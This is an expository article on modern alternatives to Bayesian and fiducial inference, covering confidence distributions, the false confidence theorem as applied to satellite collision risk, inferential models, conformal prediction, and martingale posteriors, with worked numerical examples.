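Fisher wanted to derive a parameter's distribution from the data and the model alone. His fiducial argument failed, but since the 1990s several groups of statisticians have taken up his aim. Some restrict what people may conclude from such a distribution, and others replace ordinary probabilities with upper and lower ones. Conformal prediction, which also dates from the 1990s, leaves out both the parameter and the prior.

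### Confidence distributions

Neyman's method gives an interval for whatever level of confidence a person chooses. A confidence distribution puts the limits for every level on a single curve. Suppose someone measures a quantity μ once, with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and gets 2. Her upper 95 per cent limit for μ is 2 + 1.645, or 3.645, because a measurement falls more than 1.645 below the true value only 5 per cent of the time. Her upper 50 per cent limit is 2, and her upper 5 per cent limit is 0.355. The curve through all these limits is

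C(μ) = Φ(μ − 2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. For n measurements with average m and standard deviation σ, the curve is Φ(√n(μ − m)/σ).

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, call such a curve a confidence distribution if, over repeated data, its height at the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here the height for a measurement x is Φ(μ − x), and μ − x has a standard normal distribution, so this condition holds.

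The curve's height at zero, 0.023, is her confidence that μ is at most zero, and also the p-value from a one-sided test of that hypothesis. The points where the height is 0.05 and 0.95 give a 90 per cent interval from 0.36 to 3.64. If she prefers to work with the cube of μ, she can cube the limits, so Fisher's objection about changes of scale does not arise. The curve has the same formula as Fisher's fiducial distribution and the posterior from a flat prior. But Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, stress that the curve distributes confidence over values of the parameter and does not make the parameter a random quantity.

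Hjort and Schweder (2017), in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*, used the method to assess how surprising Usain Bolt's first world record was, when he ran 100 metres in 9.72 seconds in May 2008. From 195 races of 10.00 seconds or less in the previous eight years, they estimated the probability that someone would run 9.72 or faster in 2008 at 0.034, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 0.189. Geisser might have objected that this probability, unlike the record itself, could not be observed, and asked for a single forecast instead.

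The curve is unreliable for some other claims. Suppose μ is 2, so that the claim that μ lies outside the range from 1.9 to 2.1 is false. A normal curve with standard deviation 1 never has more than 0.08 of its area over a range that narrow. Whatever the measurement, a person who reads the curve as an ordinary probability distribution will therefore be at least 92 per cent sure of the false claim. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) give a similar example in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* and say that these distributions support reliable conclusions only about one-sided claims, such as "μ is at most 3".

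Each new question therefore needs its own confidence distribution, and sometimes the answer is uninformative. Schweder and Hjort describe economists who wanted to know how much weight an index for Norway should give the interest rate relative to the exchange rate. The weight was a ratio of two regression coefficients, and its 95 per cent interval ran from zero to infinity. The true weight is certain to lie in that interval, so 95 per cent cannot be the probability that the interval contains it.

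### Inverting the equation that generates the data

For a single measurement x = μ + z, where z is a standard normal error, Fisher's fiducial argument amounts to writing μ = x − z and treating z as still random after seeing x. According to *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026), the argument depends on being able to work out any one of x, μ and z from the other two. In 2009 Jan Hannig proposed generalised fiducial inference, which extends the method to models where this is impossible.

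A difficulty arises when there are more equations than unknowns. If a statistician measures μ twice and gets 2 and 3, the second error must exceed the first by exactly 1. Hannig's method keeps only the pairs of errors that meet this condition. Given that difference, the average of the two errors is still normal with mean zero and variance 1/2, so μ has a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance 1/2. But the condition has probability zero, and in more complicated models the answer depends on how the statistician approximates it. The usual formula multiplies the likelihood by a factor that measures how much the simulated data change when the parameter changes. This factor takes the place of a prior, though it may depend on the data.

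Coin tosses present the opposite difficulty, because the data and the random numbers give a range for θ instead of a single value. A statistician can simulate a toss by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and calling it heads if the number is at most θ. Seven heads in ten tosses then mean that θ lies between the seventh and eighth smallest of ten random numbers, and she has to pick a point in that range. The lower end exceeds one half with probability 848/1024, or 0.83, and the upper end with probability 968/1024, or 0.95. If she picks either end with equal probability, the probability that θ exceeds one half is 0.89, the same as from the uniform prior.

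In the 1960s the American statistician Arthur Dempster proposed reporting both 0.83 and 0.95, as lower and upper probabilities that the coin favours heads, instead of choosing a single value.

### The false confidence theorem

The false claim about the range from 1.9 to 2.1 is an instance of a general result. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, considered any method that turns data X into a probability distribution Q for a parameter, provided the distribution has a density with a finite peak. Most posteriors, fiducial distributions and confidence distributions qualify. Choose any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1. Then there is a set A that does not contain θ, for which

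P(Q(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p,

where P refers to repeated data from the model with that θ. In words, some false claim receives a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a proportion p of samples.

The proof uses a bound on the height of the density's peak. This height varies from sample to sample, but some number η is at least as large in a proportion p of samples. In those samples, a band of width α/η around θ has probability at most η × α/η = α, so the region outside it has probability at least 1 − α. But the claim that the parameter lies in that region is false, because the band contains θ.

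A person has to know θ to draw this band, and in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) accept that the mere existence of such claims need not worry anyone. They found more serious cases among ratios and products of parameters. In one simulation, two means were 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio was 10, and each data set had a hundred measurements of each mean with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each average was 0.1, ten times the smaller mean, so the data gave little indication of whether the denominator was positive or negative. Yet in more than 80 per cent of data sets, the posterior from flat priors gave a probability of at least 95 per cent to the false claim that the ratio lay outside the range from 6 to 14.

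*Possibilistic inferential models* reports a conjecture that false confidence mostly affects claims about non-linear functions of the parameters, such as ratios and distances. The distance between two satellites is the best-known case.

### Noisy tracking and satellite collisions

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, their operators estimate the position of one relative to the other. They usually give the true relative position a normal distribution centred on the estimate, which is also the posterior from a flat prior. The satellites collide if they pass within a distance R, the sum of their radii. If the best estimate is a direct hit, with standard error S in each direction, the probability of a collision is

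1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

| Standard error S | Collision probability if the best estimate is a direct hit | If the best estimate is a miss by 5R |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 3.5R | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| 20R | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 160R | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Beyond some point, worse tracking always lowers the computed risk, an effect engineers call probability dilution. Balch and colleagues point out that standard errors above 10R are normal, since satellites are metres across and tracking errors reach hundreds of metres. An operator with such data will always calculate at least a 99.5 per cent probability of safety, even if the two satellites are heading straight at each other.

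Operators know they cannot take these figures at face value. A NASA team treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. With a standard error of 10R, this threshold identifies 91 per cent of head-on collisions, and with 20R it identifies 65 per cent. Above about 34R, which is 170 metres for two objects with a combined radius of five metres, it identifies none, because the computed probability can never reach the threshold.

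Cunen and colleagues avoid the problem by building a confidence distribution directly for the distance, without first finding one for the position. Their confidence in a collision is the probability that two satellites exactly R apart would appear at least as far apart as the tracking shows. In one of their examples, R is 2, the true distance is 1.99, the estimated distance is 5 and the standard error is 2.5. The flat prior gives a collision probability of about 0.05, while their method gives a confidence of 0.22.

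### The Bayesian reply

Balch and colleagues concluded that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". A Bayesian can first respond that the prior is at fault. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), who themselves prefer a frequentist method, observe in *Space Oddity?* that a flat prior over an infinite plane gives any finite disc no weight relative to the rest of the plane. Such a prior therefore expresses a belief that the satellites will pass infinitely far apart.

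A more realistic prior would still make collisions improbable, and commenters on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* thought this was correct. Satellites are small and most close passes are misses, so someone with no useful data should expect a miss. One commenter compared the theorem to drawing a small circle round a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have given a high probability to the bullet landing outside that circle.

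The two sides calculate different frequencies. Balch and colleagues take a pair of satellites on a collision course and ask how often the method would reveal the danger. A Bayesian takes all the passes that look alike to the operator and asks how many end in a collision. If true positions are spread evenly over a wide area and S is 10R, one in 200 passes that look like a direct hit will end in a collision, as the flat prior implies. Even with a 99.5 per cent probability of safety, the operator should move her satellite if a collision would be more than 200 times as bad as a manoeuvre.

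Balch and colleagues recommend a manoeuvre whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, which caps the proportion of collisions that operators miss. In a simple version, the operator draws a 95 per cent region for the relative position and manoeuvres if the region comes within R of a direct hit. If positions are evenly spread and S is 10R, this rule requires about 650 manoeuvres for every pass that would have been a collision. NASA's threshold requires about 490 and catches slightly fewer collisions. With S at 40R, the overlap rule requires about 9,800 manoeuvres for every such pass, and NASA's threshold never triggers a manoeuvre. The choice between the two rules depends on the cost of fuel and of a collision, not on whether a parameter may have a probability.

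The Bayesian reply works only if the prior resembles the actual distribution of passes. Records of past passes could support such a prior, whereas a physical constant has no comparable records. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability for Conjunction Analysis*, used 76,225 NASA records to compare methods, not to construct a prior. They tested the hypothesis that the satellites would miss by a safe distance, and proved that the usual collision probability is always lower than the p-value from this test. But because noisy data seldom refute a hypothesis of safety, their test is more likely to fail to detect a collision as tracking gets worse.

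### Inferential models

The statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a way to avoid false confidence in 2013. Their inferential models start from Fisher's equation x = μ + z, but they assess the uncertainty about the error z before turning it into a statement about μ. *Inferential Models* divides the method into three steps. For a single measurement of 2 with a standard normal error, they are:

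1. **Association.** The error that actually occurred was z = 2 − μ. It has a fixed value, which nobody knows.
2. **Prediction.** Draw a new standard normal number z′ and predict that the actual error was no larger in size, so that it lies between −|z′| and |z′|.
3. **Combination.** Convert this range for the error into a range for μ, from 2 − |z′| to 2 + |z′|.

Because z′ is random, the range for μ is also random. The belief in a claim is the probability that the range contains only values that make the claim true. Its plausibility is the probability that the range contains at least one such value. For instance, the claim that μ exceeds 3 has a belief of 0, because every range includes 2. Its plausibility is the probability that |z′| exceeds 1, which is 0.32.

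| Claim | Probability from a flat prior | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ is above 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| μ is above 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |
| μ is between 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| μ is below 1 or above 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The belief in a claim and the belief in its negation can add up to less than 1. The belief that μ is above 3 is 0 and the belief that it is not is 0.68, which leaves 0.32 uncommitted. Unlike ordinary probabilities, belief and plausibility do not automatically turn any doubt about a collision into confidence in a miss.

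The guarantee against false confidence holds because the plausibility of any single value of μ is the two-sided p-value for testing it. The true value therefore has a plausibility of 0.05 or less in only 5 per cent of samples. A true claim includes the true value, so it is at least as plausible. The belief in a false claim is 1 minus the plausibility of its negation, which is true, so the belief reaches 0.95 in at most 5 per cent of samples. If μ is 2, the belief that it lies outside 1.9 to 2.1 exceeds 0.92 in only about 6 per cent of samples, whereas under the flat prior the probability of that false claim was at least 0.92 in every sample.

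*Possibilistic inferential models* accepts that much of the method's mathematics is familiar from p-values. It argues that the method differs because people normally use p-values for isolated tests, whereas here a single curve covers every claim about the parameter at once. The guarantee holds even for claims chosen after seeing the data. A newer version of the method requires fewer choices. It ranks parameter values by likelihood, and the plausibility of each value is the probability, if that value were true, of getting data that fit it no better than the actual data do.

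A method that reports a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 whatever the data satisfies the guarantee, so the difficult part is getting informative answers. Belief and plausibility also give limited guidance for decisions. Someone offered a bet that μ is above 3 learns only that a fair price is between 0 and 32 cents per dollar. Lindley would have objected to this as he did to Walley's upper and lower probabilities. The basic method also assumes that nobody knows anything about the parameter beforehand, which *Possibilistic inferential models* concedes is rare in practice.

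*Inferential Models* gives some idea of how far the work had come by June 2026. It analyses a standard textbook problem in which eight schools each have an estimated effect of coaching for a US college admission test, with a standard error. If the average effect is known to be 8 points, the hypothesis that all eight schools have the same true effect has a plausibility of 0.42. The article leaves the usual case, in which the average is unknown, to a later publication. Bayesians have handled that case routinely for decades, although their answers depend noticeably on the prior for the variation between schools.

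### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues at Royal Holloway developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The method uses past cases to give a range for the next one, assuming only that all the cases are exchangeable. It needs no prior and makes no inference about a parameter.

Suppose a hospital has software that predicts how many days a patient will stay. To find out how accurate it is, a statistician tries it on nine patients whose records played no part in building it. The errors, ignoring their direction, are

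0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.3, 2.8, 3.6 and 5.2 days.

The software predicts a stay of 12 days for a tenth patient. If the ten patients are exchangeable, so are their errors, and every order of the ten errors is equally probable. The tenth patient's error has any given rank in 9! of the 10! possible orders, so each rank has probability 1/10. That error is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine exactly when it ranks among the eight smallest of all ten, which has probability 8/10. The statistician therefore predicts a stay within 3.6 days of 12, from 8.4 to 15.6 days, with 80 per cent coverage.

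In general, with n past errors and no ties, the next error is at most the kth smallest with probability

k/(n + 1).

Ties can only raise this figure. The argument holds even if the software's model is wrong or unreasonable. Bad software makes large errors and so gives wide ranges, but the coverage stays at 80 per cent. The number of past cases limits the coverage the method can guarantee. With nine errors, the highest coverage for a finite range is 90 per cent, and a statistician who insists on 95 per cent must allow every possible length of stay.

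Fisher accepted Jeffreys's probability of 1/3 for the third measurement only as a proportion of all sets of three. The 80 per cent in conformal prediction is likewise only a proportion over repetitions of the whole procedure, with a new set of nine past patients and a new tenth patient each time.

So the coverage for future patients, given these nine errors, may be higher or lower than 80 per cent. If the errors are independent, about 7 per cent of sets of nine give a range that covers less than 60 per cent of future patients. With 999 past errors, the coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 80 per cent.

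Coverage can also differ between kinds of patient, and more past cases do not solve this problem. Suppose nine patients in ten have a mild illness and the tenth has a severe one. The software is never wrong by more than a day about the mild cases, but always wrong by more than five days about the severe ones. A range with 90 per cent coverage could then include the right answer for every mild case and for no severe one, so the 90 per cent figure would mislead a doctor with a severely ill patient. She could use past errors from severe cases only, if there are enough of them. But Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for patients at every value of a continuous measurement such as blood pressure unless its ranges are uselessly wide.

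Before seeing any errors, a Bayesian who regards the ten patients as exchangeable must assign probability 0.8 to the tenth patient's error being among the eight smallest. She may revise that probability after seeing the other nine errors, and de Finetti would have expected her to.

*Possibilistic inferential models* connects conformal prediction with inferential models. A stay of 15 days would mean an error of 3.0, and three of the ten errors, counting this one, would be at least that large. The plausibility of a 15-day stay is therefore 3/10, which is a p-value, as is the plausibility of a value of μ. Unlike μ, the length of the stay will become known within weeks.

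## Posteriors built from predictions, 2021 to 2026

Conformal prediction only predicts the next observation, but some Bayesian statisticians have recently used predictions to derive a distribution for a parameter. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, argue that a person is uncertain about a parameter only because she has not seen the whole population. If she had, she could calculate its average, its median or any other quantity she wanted. A distribution for the observations she is missing therefore determines a distribution for the parameter. This use of predictions differs from Geisser's, who wanted them to replace most conclusions about parameters.

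### From predictions to a parameter

The argument relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. Suppose θ comes from a prior with a finite mean, the observations are independent given θ, and different values of θ give them different distributions. Then, with probability 1, the posterior mean after N observations converges to θ as N grows.

The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian cannot expect her opinion to move in a particular direction. Her current posterior mean equals the average of her next posterior mean over her own predictions for the next observation. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and Doob showed that a martingale like this one converges. The limit is θ because infinitely many observations reveal how often each result occurs, and those frequencies identify θ.

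It follows that she can draw a value of θ from her posterior without using the formula for the posterior. The method, called predictive resampling, has four steps:

1. Draw the next observation at random from the predictive distribution.
2. Treat it as real and update the predictive distribution.
3. Repeat until further observations hardly change the estimate.
4. Calculate the quantity of interest from the real and imaginary observations together.

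Each run of these steps gives one value, and thousands of runs give a distribution. By Doob's theorem, this distribution is the ordinary posterior if she predicts with Bayes's theorem. For the coin with a uniform prior and seven heads in ten tosses, the first imaginary toss lands heads with probability 8/12. The next lands heads with probability 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail. The proportion of heads settles at a different value in each run, and over many runs these values follow the Beta(8,4) distribution.

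Fong and colleagues illustrate the method with normal measurements whose standard deviation is 1. The prior for their mean is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Ten measurements, simulated with a true mean of 2, gave a posterior mean of 1.84 and a posterior variance of 1/11. The predictive distribution for the eleventh measurement therefore has mean 1.84 and variance 12/11. The posterior mean then moves a twelfth of the way towards the value drawn, so a draw of 2.50 would raise it to 1.895. The variance of this first move is

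(12/11)/12² = 1/132 = 1/11 − 1/12.

The second move has a variance of 1/12 − 1/13, and later moves follow the same pattern. After 1,000 imaginary measurements, the moves have a total variance of 1/11 − 1/1011, or 99 per cent of the posterior variance. The values Fong and colleagues simulated closely matched the ordinary posterior.

If the population is finite, the simulation stops when the population is complete. A pollster who has questioned ten people out of a thousand simulates the other 990 answers. De Finetti could have accepted the result, since it is a distribution for a count that someone could check. For an endless series of tosses, the method depends on a limit, and therefore on countable additivity, which he declined to assume.

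The claim that all uncertainty comes from missing observations also requires some of those observations to differ in kind from the existing ones, because more measurements from the same laboratory cannot reveal a bias that they all share.

### The Bayesian bootstrap

Doob's theorem starts with a prior. Fong and colleagues propose choosing the predictive rule directly, without a prior or a likelihood. Under the simplest rule, the next observation is equally likely to be a copy of any observation already seen. This rule leads to the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981.

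Suppose three components lasted 2, 5 and 11 months, an average of 6. An engineer draws one of these numbers at random, say 11, and puts it back with a copy, as in Pólya's urn. She now has 2, 5, 11 and 11, which average 7.25, and she draws again from these four. As she continues, the proportions of the three values converge, and before the first draw, every possible set of final proportions is equally likely. The final average has a distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.87.

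With Efron's bootstrap, she would draw three numbers from the original three, putting each one back after drawing it but adding no copies, and take their average. Over many repetitions, these averages have a standard deviation of 2.16. Efron's method simulates other samples she might have obtained, while Rubin's keeps her sample fixed and simulates the rest of the population. The two standard deviations get closer as the sample grows, and for an average of 23 observations they differ by about 2 per cent.

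The Bayesian bootstrap has no stated prior, but it implies strong assumptions. Every imaginary component lasts exactly 2, 5 or 11 months, so none lasts longer than 11. Yet if four components are exchangeable and no two last equally long, the fourth has a one in four chance of outlasting the other three. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the rule leads to a Beta(7,3) distribution for θ, which is the posterior from an improper prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). That prior puts infinite weight near 0 and near 1. If all ten tosses land heads, every future toss generated by the rule is also heads.

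### Conditions on a predictive rule

Not every predictive rule is suitable. Fong and colleagues require that a person's current probability for any event equal the average of her next probability for it, weighted by her own predictions. Laplace's rule meets this martingale condition. After seven heads in ten tosses, the average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3.

Suppose someone instead squares Laplace's odds, which gives heads odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Another head would raise this to 0.835 and a tail would lower it to 0.719, for a weighted average of 0.812. Her imaginary tosses would tend to make heads look more probable even though she had learned nothing about the coin. Under the martingale condition, the predictions converge in every run, and the average of their limits is her current prediction.

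The condition is equivalent to requiring that, given the data so far, all future observations have the same distribution. Exchangeability is a stronger requirement. Fortini and Petrone state two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for it, and both must hold at every stage:

- The prediction depends on which results have occurred but not on their order.
- Any two results have the same joint probability in either order as the next two observations.

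By de Finetti's representation theorem, a rule that satisfies both is equivalent to a model with a prior, even if the person using it has never thought about one. Laplace's rule satisfies both and corresponds to a uniform prior. The rule with squared odds satisfies the first but not the second. After seven heads in ten tosses, it gives heads then tails a probability of 0.132, but tails then heads a probability of 0.144.

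A rule can also satisfy the martingale condition without being exchangeable. Suppose someone starts with a probability of one half for heads, and after each toss moves it a third of the way towards 1 for heads or towards 0 for tails. Her probability is 4/9 after heads then tails, but 5/9 after tails then heads, because the latest toss always has the most influence. Laplace's rule moves the probability a third of the way after the first toss, a quarter after the second and a fifth after the third, and these shrinking steps give every toss the same influence.

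Fortini and Petrone explain that such a rule treats the process as changing over time, although the process gets steadily closer to being exchangeable. The person in this example assigns a probability of 18/54 to heads on the first two tosses, but 19/54 to heads on the second and third. Her conclusions may also depend on the order of the data, which is awkward if that order has no meaning, as with patients listed arbitrarily in a file.

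In *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares*, Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson (2026) avoid part of this problem in regression. Their estimate of the coefficients does not depend on the order of the data, even though their sequence of predictions is generally exchangeable only in the limit.

### Has the prior gone or moved?

An exchangeable predictive rule still involves a prior, because the rule determines one. For other rules, Agnoletto and colleagues call the distribution of the limit before any data the "implicit prior", but it need not behave like an ordinary prior. The person who always moves a third of the way can settle only at 0 or 1, since at any other value the next toss would move her again. Before the first toss, she gives each limit probability one half. A Bayesian with that prior for θ would have to rule out both values after seeing a head and then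 a tail, whereas she would give probability 4/9 to the limit of 1. Her rule implies an opinion about the coin's long-run behaviour, but she does not revise that opinion by Bayes's theorem. Fong and colleagues accept this, writing that they must "forsake the usual coherence of belief updating".

The rule also determines how uncertain she is. Fortini and Petrone show that the width of the posterior depends on how much the predictions change as data arrive.

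Fong and colleagues had to make such a choice for continuous data. Their rule starts from an initial guess at the distribution of the data, which they say plays the role of a prior guess. Each new observation adds a smooth bump near its value, with a weight that shrinks as the data accumulate. A weight of 1/(i + 1) for the ith observation gave too little uncertainty, so they used (2 − 1/i)/(i + 1), which is nearly twice as large after the first few observations. They derived this weight from a simplified Bayesian mixture model, so their choice of weights still relied partly on conventional Bayesian modeling.

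The spread of the predictions is another such choice. Suppose someone has ten measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and always centres her prediction on the current average. If she predicts with a variance of 1, the resulting variance for the true mean is

1/11² + 1/12² + 1/13² + … = 0.095.

If she instead predicts with variance 1 + 1/m after m measurements, to allow for her uncertainty about the mean, she gets 0.1, exactly as with a flat prior. Agnoletto and colleagues compared the corresponding choices in 30 simulated regressions, each with 50 coefficients and 150 observations. Their 95 per cent intervals had an actual coverage of 95.5 per cent with the larger predictive variance, which reproduces a standard Bayesian model, and 93.6 per cent with the constant variance.

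A method that does not use a flat prior can still produce the errors that a flat prior causes. In the earlier example of a hundred means, the true squares add up to 100 and the squared measurements to about 200. Predictive resampling with a constant variance of 1 gives each mean a variance of 0.645, because each was measured only once. The resulting distribution for the sum of the squared means has mean 264 and standard deviation 24, so the true value of 100 is still more than six standard deviations below the distribution's mean.

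*A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes, 2024) uses the same idea to assign probabilities to whole models without stating priors. At each step, the computer selects the model that fits best and draws an observation from it. A model's probability is the proportion of runs that end with that model selected. In one of the paper's examples, the average of 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1 is 0.066, and the true mean is either 0 or some other stated value.

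If that other value is 0.2, the data are about half as probable under it as under 0, and equal prior probabilities give it a posterior probability of 0.34. Resampling gives it about 0.25. Each run starts from the hypothesis that the mean is 0 and has about an even chance of ever reaching a point where both hypotheses fit equally well. A run that reaches that point is equally likely to end with either hypothesis. No fixed prior probabilities reproduce this procedure's answers for all possible data.

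Fong and colleagues say that choosing a predictive rule is "no more subjective than the selection of a likelihood function". That may be true, but someone who demands evidence for every prior can demand it for the rule too. The rule does have the advantage that she can score its predictions against real observations, as Dawid recommended. But she may not learn much from the first few hundred predictions about how the rule will behave over the thousands of imaginary observations that follow.

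### Intervals that are too narrow

Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, examined what happens when a rule predicts badly. Their simplest example estimates a population mean using a rule that correctly centres its predictions on the current average but gives them only half the variance of the data. The posterior variance is also half what it should be, so a nominal 95 per cent interval extends 1.39 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and its coverage in large samples is 83 per cent. In simulations of several settings, with 200 data sets each, coverage ranged from 77 to 85.5 per cent.

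Their remedy is to draw 50 new samples from the original observations, as in Efron's bootstrap, and start 20 runs from each, instead of starting all 1,000 from the original data. The variation between samples adds the variance that the bad predictions left out, and coverage rose to between 97 and 99.5 per cent. When the predictions are good, however, the remedy doubles the variance and makes the intervals about 41 per cent wider than they need to be.

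Wang and colleagues also simulated regressions with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. Their model assumed that all the errors had the same variance, but for some observations the true variance was five times as large. The table gives results for the 50 nonzero coefficients, averaged over 80 data sets.

| Method | Coverage of 95 per cent intervals | Average length |
|---|---|---|
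| Predictive resampling | 78.5% | 0.72 |
| Ordinary Bayesian posterior | 78.7% | 0.73 |
| Resampling from 50 bootstrap samples | 92.4% | 2.84 |

The ordinary posterior failed just as badly, so the error model was at fault, not the missing prior. The bootstrap samples improved coverage but made the intervals almost four times as long. Using them also gives up the principle that the observed data stay fixed and only the missing observations vary, which Fong and colleagues had used to distinguish their approach from frequentist methods.

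### Imaginary patients

In regression, simulating a future patient's response requires first choosing that patient's age, dose and any other covariates in the model. An ordinary Bayesian analysis does not need a distribution for future covariates. In predictive resampling, researchers have usually copied the covariates of patients already in the data.

Sun and Fong (2026) show in *On the design distribution for predictive Bayesian regression* that this can fail when there are more coefficients than patients. A simple case shows why. If every patient in a study took both of two drugs or neither, no number of imaginary patients copied from them could separate the drugs' effects. The estimated difference would never change during the simulation, so the method would assign it no uncertainty, even though the study contains no information about it.

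In an example with 100 observations and 400 coefficients, copying the observed covariates gave a visibly wrong posterior. Drawing covariates from either their true distribution or a standard normal distribution chosen for convenience gave the right one. When the predictions come from Bayes's theorem, the distribution of the imaginary covariates does not affect the posterior, as long as they vary enough to identify every coefficient.

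For some of the newer rules, the choice of imaginary covariates does matter. With one rule from 2023, doubling their variance doubles the posterior variance of the coefficient, even though the data are the same. Sun and Fong rescale each update so that the posterior mean and variance no longer depend on this choice. They tested their method on 200 simulated data sets with 250 observations and 500 coefficients, only five of them nonzero. For those five, its 95 per cent intervals covered the true value 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent for Gibbs sampling, a standard way of simulating an ordinary posterior. The intervals were similar in length. The new method took 0.12 seconds per data set and Gibbs sampling took about a minute, which explains much of the interest in these methods.

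### Rules that are not martingales

Some natural rules fail the martingale condition. One such rule predicts each measurement from a normal distribution centred on the current average, with a constant variance of 1. Its averages form a martingale, but its predictive distributions do not. After ten measurements, it gives the eleventh a variance of 1. The twelfth, predicted from the same point, has a variance of 1 + 1/11², or about 1.008, because the eleventh measurement will have changed the average.

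Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, prove that the predictive distributions from such rules can still converge, with the observations becoming exchangeable in the limit. At each stage, they compare the prediction for the next observation with the prediction for the one after it. The result holds if the differences shrink fast enough for their sum over all stages to be finite. In the normal example, they shrink like 1/n², which is fast enough.

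The result also covers kernel estimators, which spread a small bump of probability around each past observation. These satisfy the martingale condition only if the bumps have zero width, which turns them into the Bayesian bootstrap. With wider bumps, the simulated population spreads out, because the computer draws each imaginary observation from an already blurred version of the data and then blurs it again. Battiston and Cappello prove convergence if the bumps narrow very quickly, for example in proportion to e⁻ⁿ. Widths that shrink like a power of 1/n, as is usual in density estimation, do not meet this condition, but Battiston and Cappello do not show that the condition is necessary.

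Without the martingale condition, the current prediction is no longer the average of the possible limits. In the normal example with ten measurements, the predictive variance is 1 for the next observation but 1.095 for one in the distant future. Someone using the rule therefore makes different predictions for observations that she has no reason to distinguish.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2025), in *A New Look at Fiducial Inference*, use rules of this kind to revive Fisher's fiducial argument. They start with an estimate, draw an observation from the model as if the estimate were the true value, update the estimate, and repeat. The distribution of the limit of these estimates is their "Doob fiducial" distribution. For a normal mean with known variance 1, it is close to Fisher's. After ten measurements its variance is 0.095, compared with 0.1 for Fisher's.

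The two differ more for the ten components that lasted 5 months on average. If component lifetimes are exponential, Fisher's fiducial distribution for the true average has mean 5.56 and standard deviation 1.96. In the sequential version, each run multiplies the estimate by a series of random factors

(m + z)/(m + 1), for m = 10, 11, 12 and so on,

where each z is a fresh draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The factors average 1, so the distribution keeps a mean of 5, and its standard deviation is 1.58.

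Bissiri and colleagues regard Fisher's argument as a heuristic and their own as a principled replacement, because Doob's theorem explains how an infinite sample determines a parameter. But the theorem concerns predictions that come from a prior, and they make their predictions without one. For exponential lifetimes, Fisher's limits have exact coverage. The sequential distribution's upper limits are lower, so they fall below the true average more often than their stated level allows.
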